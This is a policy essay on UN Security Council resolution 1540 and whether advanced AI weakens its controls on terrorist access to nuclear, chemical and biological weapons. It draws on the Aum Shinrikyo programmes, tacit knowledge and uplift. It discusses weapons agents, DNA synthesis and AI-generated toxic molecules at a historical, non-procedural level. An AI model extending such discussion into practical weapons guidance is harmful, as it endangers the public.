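# Terrorist access to advanced AI and the controls on weapons of mass destruction

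## Why resolution 1540 targets non-state actors and what it requires

On 28 April 2004 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which obliges every member state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. It also covers missiles and other means of delivering these weapons. Diplomats and lawyers commonly group the three classes as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The operative paragraphs do not list radiological devices, which are a separate category and scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

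Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities that the resolution covers. The definition includes terrorist groups, but it applies equally to a smuggler, a broker or a manufacturing company that trades without the proper licence.

Most of the controls that states must set up apply to physical things, such as stockpiles, laboratories and shipments, and to the people who handle them, such as customers. Artificial intelligence (AI) offers technical explanation and advice that does not pass through customs. At the Council's annual briefing on the resolution in March 2026, China's ambassador Fu Cong counted AI among the technologies that people could misuse for proliferation, as Xinhua reported in *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). How much AI weakens the controls depends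 on what they are, and a particular gap in the law as it stood in 2004 shaped them.

### What the treaties left open

Three treaties already dealt with these weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and the other parties promise not to receive them. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 must destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use, must not transfer them to anyone, and must prohibit and prevent their production. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes furthest, because it has a system for verifying compliance and requires each party to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction, including through criminal law, from doing what the party itself may not do.

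International law already covered private persons to some extent before 2004. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), a briefing paper for the London institute Chatham House, argues that the treaties were mainly concerned with states, dealt with private activity inadequately, and gave too little attention to delivery systems and related materials. The treaties also bound only the states that had joined. The United Nations had 191 members at the time, while the Chemical Weapons Convention had 164 parties and the Biological Weapons Convention 151. India, Israel and Pakistan had not joined the NPT, and North Korea had announced that it was leaving.

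Export controls had the same weakness. Groups of supplier states had agreed informally not to export listed sensitive goods without a licence, but most states did not belong to these groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 40 members, and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological items, had just over 30. A trafficker who set up in a country outside both the treaties and the supplier groups might break no law.

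Nearly every delegation that spoke in the Council in April 2004 accepted that there was a gap. Algeria's ambassador, who had serious doubts about the method, said that nothing in the treaties could fully protect against such weapons reaching terrorists. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, disagreed. The UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2004), the verbatim record of the 22 April debate, shows him arguing that the treaties already prescribed most of the necessary legislation and that their parties could negotiate the rest. The figures above weaken his argument, because the treaties applied only to their members, and Pakistan itself was not a party to the NPT.

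### From September 2001 to the vote

The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed what the Council was willing to do about terrorism. Within weeks it passed resolution 1373, which obliged all states to adopt a wide range of counter-terrorism measures and set up a committee to follow their progress. The Council also noted in the resolution a close connection between international terrorism and the illegal movement of nuclear, chemical and biological materials. Resolution 1373 later became the model for the form and institutional arrangements of resolution 1540.

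The idea of doing the same for weapons of mass destruction had several sources, which Datan (2005) traces in *Security Council Resolution 1540*. In early 2003 the United Kingdom circulated a paper within the European Union that suggested a "Counter-Proliferation Committee". In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, an arrangement among willing states to stop suspect cargoes at sea, in the air and on land. On 23 September 2003 he asked the UN General Assembly for a new Council resolution calling on all members to make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on their territory. The five permanent members of the Council had a first draft in October.

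During the negotiations, the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan came to light. Khan was the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and RFE/RL reported in 2004 that Pakistan had admitted his part in an international network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. In a February 2004 speech, Bush described one of the network's deliveries. The *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was intercepted while carrying parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from a factory in Malaysia to Libya. Bush used the case to press the Council to pass the resolution quickly.

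Khan's known customers were governments, so the case for controlling non-state actors rested on the great damage private suppliers could do by selling to states, as well as on the fear that terrorists would build weapons. A network with engineers in one country, a workshop in another and a ship registered in a third could exploit gaps between national laws. Akram said in the April debate that non-state actors had often been the instruments of states seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that Pakistan had dismantled a network of this kind. Romania's ambassador thought the supply routes of states and non-state actors were starting to merge.

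Datan doubts that the resolution would have caught Khan himself, because his business appears to have been bound up with the Pakistani state, where officials had blurred the lines of authority so that they could deny involvement. Under the resolution's definition, someone who acts under a state's lawful authority is not a non-state actor, and the state concerned is usually the best placed to say whether he did. India raised a related worry in the debate, that governments might escape responsibility by describing proliferation as private enterprise. The definition's weakness does limited damage because the resolution's duties to guard materials and control exports apply to everyone, including officials.

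The draft changed considerably over six months. Versions from December 2003 called on states to "interdict" suspect shipments if necessary, in the language of Bush's initiative. China was the last permanent member to agree, and did so only after the word was removed. Between 16 and 19 December the drafters added "equipment and technology" to the controls, which extended them far beyond weapons and their ingredients. The ten elected members of the Council joined the formal negotiation in March 2004. Six states outside the core group of sponsors, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, then obtained an open debate, which was unusual for a draft resolution, and more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak. The final text added another reference to disarmament and gave the monitoring committee two years instead of six months. The record of the adoption meeting on 28 April, the UN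 Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2004), lists the sponsors as France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### What the operative paragraphs require

The binding force of each paragraph depends on its verb. The first three contain the core obligations, in which the Council "decides" that all states "shall" act. Most of the later ones use the language of encouragement: "calls upon", "invites" or "recognizes".

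Paragraph 1 of the resolution bars governments from giving any support to non-state actors that try to develop, make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them.

Under paragraph 2, which concerns criminal law, each state must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid any non-state actor to do the things on that list. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and people who assist or finance the work. Because the Council added the words "in particular for terrorist purposes", which emphasize terrorism without limiting the laws to it, a state that punished only terrorists would fall short. Its laws must also make it possible to punish a dealer motivated only by money.

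Paragraph 3 is the longest and the most expensive to carry out. It requires domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", a term that takes in listed equipment and technology as well as substances. The controls come under four heads:

- Accounting and security. Someone must know what exists and where it is, and keep it secure in production, use, storage and transport.
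- Physical protection of the same items.
- Border controls and policing, to detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering. A broker arranges a sale between others and may never touch the goods.
- Export and trans-shipment controls. These extend to goods in transit, to re-export, and to services such as financing and transport. They include end-user controls, meaning checks on who will finally receive an item and for what, and there must be civil or criminal penalties for violations.

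Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that paragraph 3, unlike paragraph 2, is not confined to non-state actors. A state has to control the items whoever holds them, whether an army, a company or a university. The resolution therefore covers non-proliferation generally as well as counter-terrorism, and the weakness Datan identified in the definition does less harm as a result.

Paragraph 4 of the resolution creates a committee and calls on each state to submit a first report within six months. Paragraph 5 says that nothing in the resolution may conflict with the rights and duties of parties to the three treaties, or alter the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversee nuclear and chemical commitments. Paragraph 6 deals with control lists, which name the goods, software and technology that may leave a country only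 with a licence. The Council recognised that these lists were useful and called upon states to develop them "when necessary", but it did not impose a common list. Pakistan had objected that lists drawn up by closed groups of states could not bind non-members.

Paragraph 7 invites states with the means to help those that lack laws, experience or money. Paragraph 8 asks governments, among other things, to strengthen the treaties and to tell industry and the public about their obligations. Paragraph 9 calls for dialogue, and paragraph 10 calls for cooperative action against trafficking. Paragraph 10 is all that remains of the early language on interdiction. In paragraph 11, the Council said it would monitor implementation closely and might take further decisions.

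Two phrases in the resolution are open to interpretation. "Appropriate effective" is not defined, so states with very different laws can each claim to comply. France's ambassador presented this as an advantage during the debate, saying that the Council was setting goals and each state would choose its own penalties and practical measures. The resolution also defines means of delivery as only those unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry these weapons, which excludes the ordinary trade in drones and rockets. Akram asked who would judge what a system was designed for, but the resolution does not specify who.

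### Chapter VII and the 1540 Committee

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Once the Council determines under Article 39 that such a threat exists, it may order measures short of force under Article 41, such as economic sanctions, or authorise military action under Article 42. Its decisions under this chapter bind every UN member and prevail over other treaty obligations, although in paragraph 5 of the resolution the Council chose not to override the three weapons treaties.

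Several governments feared that Chapter VII would serve as a pretext for force. The Iraq war was barely a year old, and the United States and the United Kingdom had justified it partly by reading an earlier resolution in a way that other Council members rejected. The British representative, Adam Thomson, answered that any enforcement action "would require a new Council decision". The text supports him. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that the resolution lacks the phrase the Council normally uses to authorise force, "all necessary means", and gives no state a right to board foreign ships on the high seas.

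A state that ignores resolution 1540 breaks international law but faces no automatic penalty. The 1540 Committee, which monitors how states carry out the resolution, can make the failure public by reporting it to the Security Council. Any further action would need a new Council decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

The Committee consists of all fifteen Council members, works by consensus and has a Group of Experts to assist it. Governments disagreed in 2004 about its purpose. Pakistan expected it only to collate reports and pass them on, Russia wanted it to analyse them as well, and the United Kingdom saw it as the centre of a cooperative effort in which countries would compare experience and find out where help was needed. The British view has largely prevailed. The Committee began with a two-year mandate, which was extended by two years in 2006, three in 2008 and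 ten in 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*. The Council last renewed the mandate in November 2022, through resolution 2663.

The Committee works from national reports, in which governments describe the laws and measures they have or plan to adopt. Its experts use these reports and other official information to fill in an implementation matrix for each state, a standard table that lists the resolution's requirements alongside the measures the state has taken. An empty cell may mean that the state has no such law, or only that nobody has reported it. Even where the matrix shows that a law exists, it gives little indication of whether customs officers apply it.

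A state with gaps in its matrix may request assistance, which the Committee tries to match with an offer from another state or an organisation. The Committee has little or no aid budget of its own, so much depends on donors. Costa Rica is an example of the process working well. At a workshop in April 2026, more than 40 officials and other participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked on a national action plan, with German funding and help from the UN's disarmament office and the Organization of American States.

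### How far states have carried it out

By the spring of 2005 the Committee had received 112 national reports, many of them after the October 2004 deadline. By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted a first report and 157 states had named a national point of contact, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. *1540er* (2026), the June newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, also gives the figure of 157.

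These numbers measure participation. A first report may be two decades old and may describe intentions; Liberia's most recent report, for example, dates from 2013. The record on actual controls is worse. Six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had enacted national export control laws by March 2026, almost 22 years after the Council made such controls compulsory. The missing laws matter because the region has busy ports and a growing electronics industry. The Committee's 2016 comprehensive review found a similar pattern worldwide. States had taken more measures than in 2011, but many still had gaps in securing the relevant materials. The next review is due by December 2027.

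In March 2026 the Group of Experts had only six of its nine members. The Committee had no chair because Council members were still negotiating over who would lead which subsidiary body, and the United States gave the annual briefing as Council president for the month. In 2025 the Committee went through six drafts of its yearly programme of work without agreeing on any. A British diplomat who worked on the 2026 programme told the UN newsletter that it passed after a single draft, partly because its drafters deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement.

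The experts themselves are one of those subjects. The Committee must approve their proposals, and a single objection can block one. According to Security Council Report, the United States wants less of this oversight, while Russia insists that the experts work under the Committee's strict direction. In November 2025 the United States complained that one Council member had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. This leaves the Committee in a poor position to review the laws of 193 states, as it must, and matters for any proposal to give it new technical subjects.

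### The objection that the Council was legislating

The Council usually acts on a particular situation, such as an invasion or a civil war. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 instead set general rules for all states about a type of conduct, with no end date. Critics said this was legislation, and that the Council's fifteen members had no right to legislate for all 191 members of the UN.

India's ambassador warned that the practice could upset the Charter's balance between the Council and the General Assembly. He said the Council would now both define the rules and monitor them, and asked who would monitor the monitors. Iran's *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* denied that the Charter allowed the Council to act as a "global legislature". Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national parliaments. *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by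 Widespread Agreement with Intent*, a United Nations press summary of the debate, paraphrases South Africa as calling any far-reaching power to order changes in national law unjust and unsustainable.

Akram's objection was sharper. He thought the Council was the wrong body to supervise other countries' non-proliferation, because five of its members kept nuclear weapons and could veto any decision. He also denied that the threat was imminent enough to justify using Chapter VII. Many states without nuclear weapons shared part of this complaint, because they thought the resolution pressed them to control materials but required very little disarmament from the nuclear powers.

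The sponsors' replies to the charge that the Council was legislating were not entirely consistent. The British and American representatives argued that a treaty would take years and that only the Council could act at once. France maintained that the Council was not legislating in the full sense, because it was setting aims and leaving the means to states. Spain more or less conceded that the Council was legislating for the whole international community, and argued that it ought therefore to do so by consensus. The Philippines accepted the resolution as an exceptional measure for a new threat. New Zealand called it a stopgap and not the best solution.

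One way to judge the argument from urgency is to compare resolution 1540 with the convention on nuclear terrorism. States had been negotiating the convention since before the 2001 attacks, and the General Assembly adopted it in April 2005, a year after the vote on resolution 1540. Ordinary treaty-making could produce a result, but it took seven years of talks to cover one of the three classes of weapon, and the convention would bind only the states that chose to join.

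The argument that states were consulted is weaker. The Council did hold an unusual open debate, but Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst observe that it led to very few amendments and that the important bargaining took place in private, at first only between the United States and the United Kingdom. Datan adds that resolution 1373 had borrowed from a treaty on terrorist financing that states had already negotiated, while resolution 1540 had no such treaty to draw on.

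Pakistan nevertheless voted in favour. In its statement that day, *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the Pakistan Mission to the UN said that the sponsors had revised the draft three times and had assured members that specific legislation remained a matter for each state. It repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", even though the resolution obliges every state to pass laws. This position broadly reflects the compromise, in which governments accepted the resolution's content but reserved their position on the principle of the Council legislating for states.

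Whether the Council should have a legislative role has never been settled. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes a 2007 Council debate in which Indonesia again questioned that role and Cuba complained of deliberately ambiguous provisions. South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru argued in the same debate that small states can find reporting difficult. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst had proposed a practical test: whether states would continue to treat such resolutions as binding and carry them out. By that standard the resolution has done well. The Council has kept renewing the Committee, all but eight states have reported, and every Council member affirmed the resolution's continuing relevance at the March 2026 briefing. Acceptance may be shallow in places, since filing a report is easier than running a working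 licensing office. But a government that argued in 2026 that resolution 1540 does not bind it would find little support.

The dispute still limits what states will agree to. States that reluctantly accepted general duties on the promise that they could choose how to carry them out are likely to resist a detailed list of obligations. In March 2026, China coupled its warning about AI with a protest against the abuse of export controls.

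### Terms for the AI systems involved

Artificial intelligence now comes up regularly in discussions of the resolution. UNODA reports that participants at a forum of Japanese and Philippine officials and companies in Manila in March 2026 treated AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as a central challenge for export controls, because these technologies cross borders in intangible as well as physical form. UNODA is also seeking funds to develop an AI tool to help national authorities recognise controlled items. "AI" can mean quite different things in these discussions, and a control that works on one kind may be useless on another.

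A *language model*, such as the one behind a chat assistant, is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Developers also connect language models to search engines, programming tools and other software so that the models can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Training sets the values of a vast set of numbers inside the model, called parameters or *weights*, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

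It therefore matters where the weights are kept. The provider of a *hosted model* keeps them on its own computers. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider can record these, refuse some of them, or close an account. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights for anyone to download. A user can then run the model privately and alter it, including its training to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer cannot monitor its use or recall the copies. One company may offer both kinds.

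A *biological AI model* is trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, whereas a language model is trained mainly on human writing. Biological models predict how biological molecules will behave or propose new ones, and researchers use them in medicine and basic science. Their output is typically a sequence, a structure or a score, which means little to someone without training in biology.

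*Uplift*, the measure that connects these systems to the risk of weapons, is the improvement in a person's performance on a task when using AI rather than other resources, such as the internet. If 40 in 100 people complete a laboratory exercise with ordinary web access and 50 in 100 complete it when they also have a language model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Uplift depends on the user as much as on the model, since a novice and a trained chemist get stuck in different places. A model can give accurate technical answers and still provide little uplift if the same answers are easy to find elsewhere or if the user's main difficulty is with the hands-on work.

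## The assumptions on which the controls rest

The six assumptions below, about how terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, are inferences from the measures in Security Council resolution 1540. They are what must be true for the measures to work. The Council did not write its assumptions down, and a diplomat who took part in the drafting might put them differently.

- Dangerous materials and equipment are scarce, and their owners can guard them. The duties to account for, secure and physically protect such items depend on this.
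- Expertise is scarce too, and it moves when trained people move. The Council added few controls on knowledge, which it covered mainly as listed "technology" and as criminal assistance to a weapons effort.
- Officials can name in advance the things that matter. Export licensing depends on control lists.
- Some state has authority over whoever holds the means to make a weapon. Every obligation in the resolution falls on a state, which must then act on the people and companies under it.
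- A weapons programme is large and slow enough for someone to notice. Border controls and policing need visible signs and time to act on them.
- Few groups want these weapons, and most prefer guns and bombs. A system of criminal laws, licences and national reports can tolerate some gaps if few people are looking for them.

The fullest historical test of these assumptions is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that sought nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and killed people with chemical ones.

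### What Aum Shinrikyo tried and what it achieved

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, when it owned about two dozen properties there and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse, then taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided that they should cause it. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says he probably made that decision after Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the group spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

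Much of the detail comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, who interviewed leading members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, notes that the Japanese authorities had taken less interest in the biological programme than in the chemical one, because the biological programme appeared to have hurt nobody. Apparently, he adds, no one had questioned the members closely about it before.

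Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme came first. In 1990 members drove trucks past the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases, releasing what they believed to be botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice. In 1993 the group tried the toxin again and also released what it hoped was anthrax, from the roof of one of its buildings and later from a truck. These attempts caused no known human casualties either. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* attributes the 1990 failure to crude production methods, which made a large stock of toxin harmless. Bleek thinks it more likely that the group never had the right bacteria, and that its anthrax was a strain used for vaccines. His explanation is probably the better one, because it is based on interviews with the people who did the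 work.

Aum ran its chemical programme in parallel, and it eventually became the main one. The group built a plant near Mount Fuji, with good equipment bought openly, and made the nerve agent sarin. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, beside a dormitory that housed three judges hearing a property case against the group. Seven people died and about 500 went to hospital. An accident stopped the plant that summer, and in the autumn the group tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, and just under 3,800 were injured.

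Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, uses a study by Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) to estimate that the programme that led to those two attacks cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. The two attacks killed 20 people, so the programme cost around $3.5 million per death. By Zhang's figures, the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed far more people, cost roughly $900,000 in the same dollars.

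Aum had money, but its biological programme lacked experienced people. The programme's head had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology, but he was not a microbiologist and had little hands-on knowledge of bacteria. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The group easily attracted scientists and engineers, most of them young, but had trouble finding any biologists.

The leadership also wasted much of its resources. Members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for plans for an earthquake machine, and they took an interest in space mirrors several miles wide. Nehorayoff and colleagues attribute the setbacks in the nuclear and chemical work to unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological limits and capricious leadership. None of these faults is specific to weapons science, and a better-run group with the same money might have avoided them.

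Bleek argues that Aum's biological programme would have failed at several stages. If Aum had obtained a dangerous organism, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its own members would almost certainly have been the first to fall ill, and its crude methods of release would have harmed few other people. He also warns against taking too much comfort from a single, very odd case, since Aum's bungling contributed about as much to the failure as the inherent difficulty of the task.

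### Materials that someone can guard

The assumption about scarce materials is most secure for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, and making either takes vast resources, infrastructure and technical skill. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), which draws on a year of surveys and interviews with specialists on all three classes of weapon, treats fissile material as the fundamental obstacle and concludes that AI cannot produce it. Aum bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. It also had money and followers in Russia during the disorder of the early 1990s, when it bought a surplus military helicopter, but it still acquired no fissile material. The Khan network faced the same obstacle as a supplier, because its centrifuge parts had to travel by ship and ships can be stopped.

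Chemical weapons depend on ingredients and equipment that also have ordinary industrial uses. These materials and machines are harder to guard because thousands of legitimate firms need to buy and sell them. Aum's plant near Mount Fuji contained equipment that any manufacturer might have ordered.

For biological weapons the assumption was doubtful even in 2004. Microbes occur in nature and multiply, so a laboratory cannot account for them the way a nuclear plant accounts for its fuel. Even so, record-keeping and locked doors seem to have kept Aum, a rich and determined group, away from the most reliable sources, years before resolution 1540 made such measures compulsory everywhere. Aum avoided legitimate culture collections, which supply microbes to researchers, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase. It apparently tried to steal a sample from a laboratory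 and failed. These measures did not stop a sympathiser from then giving it the vaccine strain, and insiders remain the weak point of any system based on guarding a stock.

Guarding physical samples has also become a weaker control since 2004. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how DNA synthesis, once confined to specialised facilities, is now widely available from commercial providers and increasingly from benchtop machines. Biotechnology companies can also store the genetic sequences of pathogens as data and share them over networks. A guard protects only the physical sample, so where someone could rebuild an organism from its sequence, control has to move to the point where the DNA is made.

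### Things that officials can put on a list

Control lists matter more in resolution 1540 than its non-binding paragraph 6 suggests. The UN Security Council limited "related materials" to items covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists, so anything else falls outside the definition, even if it could help someone make a weapon.

This was a sensible way to write the rule in 2004. The supplier groups already kept lists, past state programmes had shown which items mattered, and customs officers need something definite to check against. The preamble also stated that controls should not hamper peaceful cooperation. A list limits the burden on trade because items not on it can move freely unless a national law restricts them.

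Aum chose sarin, anthrax and botulinum toxin, all well-known threats that would not have surprised anyone who compiled such a list. Its purchases are a harder test of the controls, because export licensing applies when goods cross a border, and Aum was a Japanese customer that could buy much of what it needed at home. Domestic controls under the other parts of paragraph 3 would have had to catch those purchases, and a firm filling an ordinary order had little reason to suspect a religious group of planning mass murder.

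Control lists are also based on what their compilers already know. Vestergaard (2025), in *A Critical Juncture*, cites an experiment in which researchers used a repurposed drug-discovery model to identify 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Chan and colleagues add that some of these were new. Identifying a molecule is far from making a weapon, and compilers can respond by listing whole families of substances, but they will always be adding to the list after the discovery. Know-how is also hard to list. An official can list a design document or a piece of software by name, but it is much harder to define in advance which explanations or answers should need a licence.

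### Expertise, and whether it can be written down

When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, scientific papers were already public and could not be withdrawn. The Council could safely leave them uncontrolled if making a weapon still required people who had done similar work. Governments can employ, watch or prosecute such people. When Aum Shinrikyo's chemical plant was out of action, the group looked for engineers to hire, which suggests that its leaders thought they needed skilled people more than documents.

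Scholars of weapons programmes explain this by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), whose work Zhang summarises, identified a lack of it as a binding constraint on weapons programmes, which would mean that extra money or better documents achieve little until somebody supplies the missing skill. She divided actors into novices, who have a general education; sub-experts, who know the theory of a discipline but have never worked on weapons; and experts, who have both theory and practice. Aum's senior biologist was at best a sub-expert, and he was working outside his discipline.

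Revill and Jefferson (2013) applied Collins's division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal forms to biological weapons. The weak form comes closest to what a person could write down. Somatic knowledge belongs to the body and the senses, as when a technician sees at a glance that a culture has gone wrong. Communal knowledge belongs to a group who work together, and a member who leaves cannot take all of it along. The distinction affects what outside help can do, because a clearer manual might supply much of the weak form but very little of the others.

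The argument is stronger for biology than for chemistry. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig at the launch of his study as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." He added that with chemical weapons, someone with the right training can follow a recipe. Aum allows a fair comparison because its work on both had the same leader, money and period, and only the chemical weapons killed anyone.

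The Aum case is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than writers sometimes imply. If Aum never had a dangerous organism, its biological programme failed before most of the difficult laboratory work began. Bleek would reply that finding and isolating the right organism is itself a specialised skill. Even so, nobody can separate the effect of missing skill from that of bad management, or infer from the group's failure how a patient team with one good microbiologist would have done.

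Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument say that laboratory work now requires less manual skill. A person can order DNA from a company without knowing how to make it. Kits that package a standard procedure, and robots that carry one out, can replace other manual skills. Vestergaard writes that automated laboratories, 3D printing and miniaturised equipment, combined with AI, considerably lower the technical and logistical barriers for hostile actors. Commercial suppliers and automated equipment were in use before language models became popular, so AI advice now helps people overcome a barrier that had already been partly lowered. Chan and colleagues also cite a recent analysis contending that researchers overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier and therefore understate the risk from AI.

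Most of the specialists in Bajema and Zarka's study disagree with the stronger versions of this criticism. They think that AI may extend what sophisticated actors can do but does not transform what less skilled groups can do, because hands-on experience is still essential. Chan and colleagues likewise read the controlled laboratory trials as evidence that physical execution remains a substantial barrier.

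The steps needed to make and use a weapon give a further reason for caution about the critics' case. Bajema and Zarka divide the work into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery, and point out that a group must master all five. Companies sell services that help with the early steps because medicine and industry need them. There is hardly any civilian market for turning a pathogen into a weapon, so a terrorist group cannot buy that step. A supplier hired for a difficult task also sees the order and can refuse it, whereas nobody outside the group sees a skilled member at work.

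The critics are therefore most persuasive about common laboratory procedures that businesses already sell, and least persuasive about the later stages of making a weapon. A trained chemist with money and a place to work never faced a very high barrier to making chemical weapons.

### States with authority, and programmes large enough to see

In 2004 it was reasonable to work through governments, because materials, factories and people are on some state's territory, and only a state can license, inspect and arrest. The preamble to Resolution 1540 recorded that most states had taken "effective measures" to secure sensitive materials, which overstated what they had done, given the gaps the 1540 Committee later found. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst cautioned in September 2004 that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether the Committee and supportive states could get it carried out worldwide.

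State authority can fail when a government loses control of its territory, as happened in Iraq and Syria when the jihadist organisation Islamic State seized large areas of both countries. An obligation on either government to license equipment and secure laboratories had little effect where its officials could not go. *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021) compares Islamic State with Aum to find out what affects such groups' development and use of chemical weapons, and describes the threat as enduring.

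Aum shows a different kind of failure, because Japan was a capable state with full control of its territory and still acted late. In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three of the group's leaders for fraudulently buying land, without knowing that Aum was building chemical weapons facilities on it. The arrests accidentally interrupted two secret weapons programmes, because the group expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. It did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992.

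The police had another opportunity in 1993. Neighbours complained of a foul smell and a strange residue around the building from which Aum was trying to spread anthrax. Officers took samples, but no one tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Jurisdictional problems, a reluctance to investigate a religious organisation and a lack of initiative held the authorities back. When police finally planned large raids in March 1995, Asahara found out. On 18 March he ordered his followers to prepare the sarin, probably to cause enough chaos to avert the raids, and they attacked the subway two days later. The raids went ahead on 22 March and led to hundreds of arrests.

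Aum's programme was thus large enough for people to notice, and they did, but the police had no reason to connect a bad smell with biological weapons. Resolution 1540 helps somewhat by requiring states to make such work a crime in itself, so that investigators need not wait for a victim, but it cannot ensure that a local police officer would suspect anthrax. Its preamble cites those on the UN's terrorist sanctions list as examples of dangerous non-state actors, but Aum did its weapons research as a legally recognised religious body.

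Aum set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and attacked the subway in 1995, which gave the authorities about five years to discover its work. Most terrorist plots leave the police much less time. Zhang cites a study by Smith, Gruenwald and Damphousse (2017) of terrorism cases in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Of the 272 cases with usable information on timing, about one in five took ten days or less to plan, and 98 per cent were over within three years. If unconventional weapons keep taking years to make, investigators will have more time to discover those plots than they have to discover a planned knife attack.

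The advantage would shrink if small teams could do the work. A large organisation can divide tasks and survive setbacks, and Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) found a link between a terrorist group's size and connections and the number of people it kills. But size also exposes a group to informers, neighbours and tax inspectors. In Aum, only about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Many others worked in the facilities, often without knowing what they were for. Zhang describes a hypothetical radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months, with little money, in a shared university laboratory. This person would need no factory and might buy nothing unusual. The main obstacles would be the difficulty of the work and the alertness of colleagues.

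### How few groups have tried

Data on intent are thin, but they support the same conclusion. In the summer of 2001, Rosenau wrote in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that only one group had ever attempted to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. Bleek, writing a decade or so later, counted two known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's programme and the anthrax letters mailed to news organisations and the US Congress in 2001. His narrow category excludes cruder acts such as the 1984 poisonings by the Rajneeshee, a religious group in the United States. Still, two cases in several decades is very few compared with the thousands of attacks with guns and explosives.

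Such counts include only the attempts that somebody discovered. Nobody outside Aum noticed its 1990 releases at the time, and if the group had disbanded in 1992, the world might never have heard of them. Other failures may have stayed secret. A successful mass-casualty attack is less likely to have gone unrecognised, so the record is a better guide to how often groups succeed than to how often they try.

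Terrorists' spending also suggests modest ambitions. Oftedal (2015), one of Zhang's sources, examined 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, and nearly all of them cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Aum's sarin programme cost more than a thousand times that amount. Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, advocated anthrax in his manifesto, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained any, and he carried out his 2011 attacks with a bomb and firearms.

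Bajema and Zarka offer two explanations. Conventional weapons are usually much easier to acquire, use and control for a particular effect. Violent groups also tend to stay with methods they know, and judging by history, risk analysts often overestimate how willing these groups are to try new ones. Bajema and Zarka add that information about biological harm has become more accessible over the past three decades, yet few non-state actors have moved from interest to action. They conclude that intent deserves as much attention as capability.

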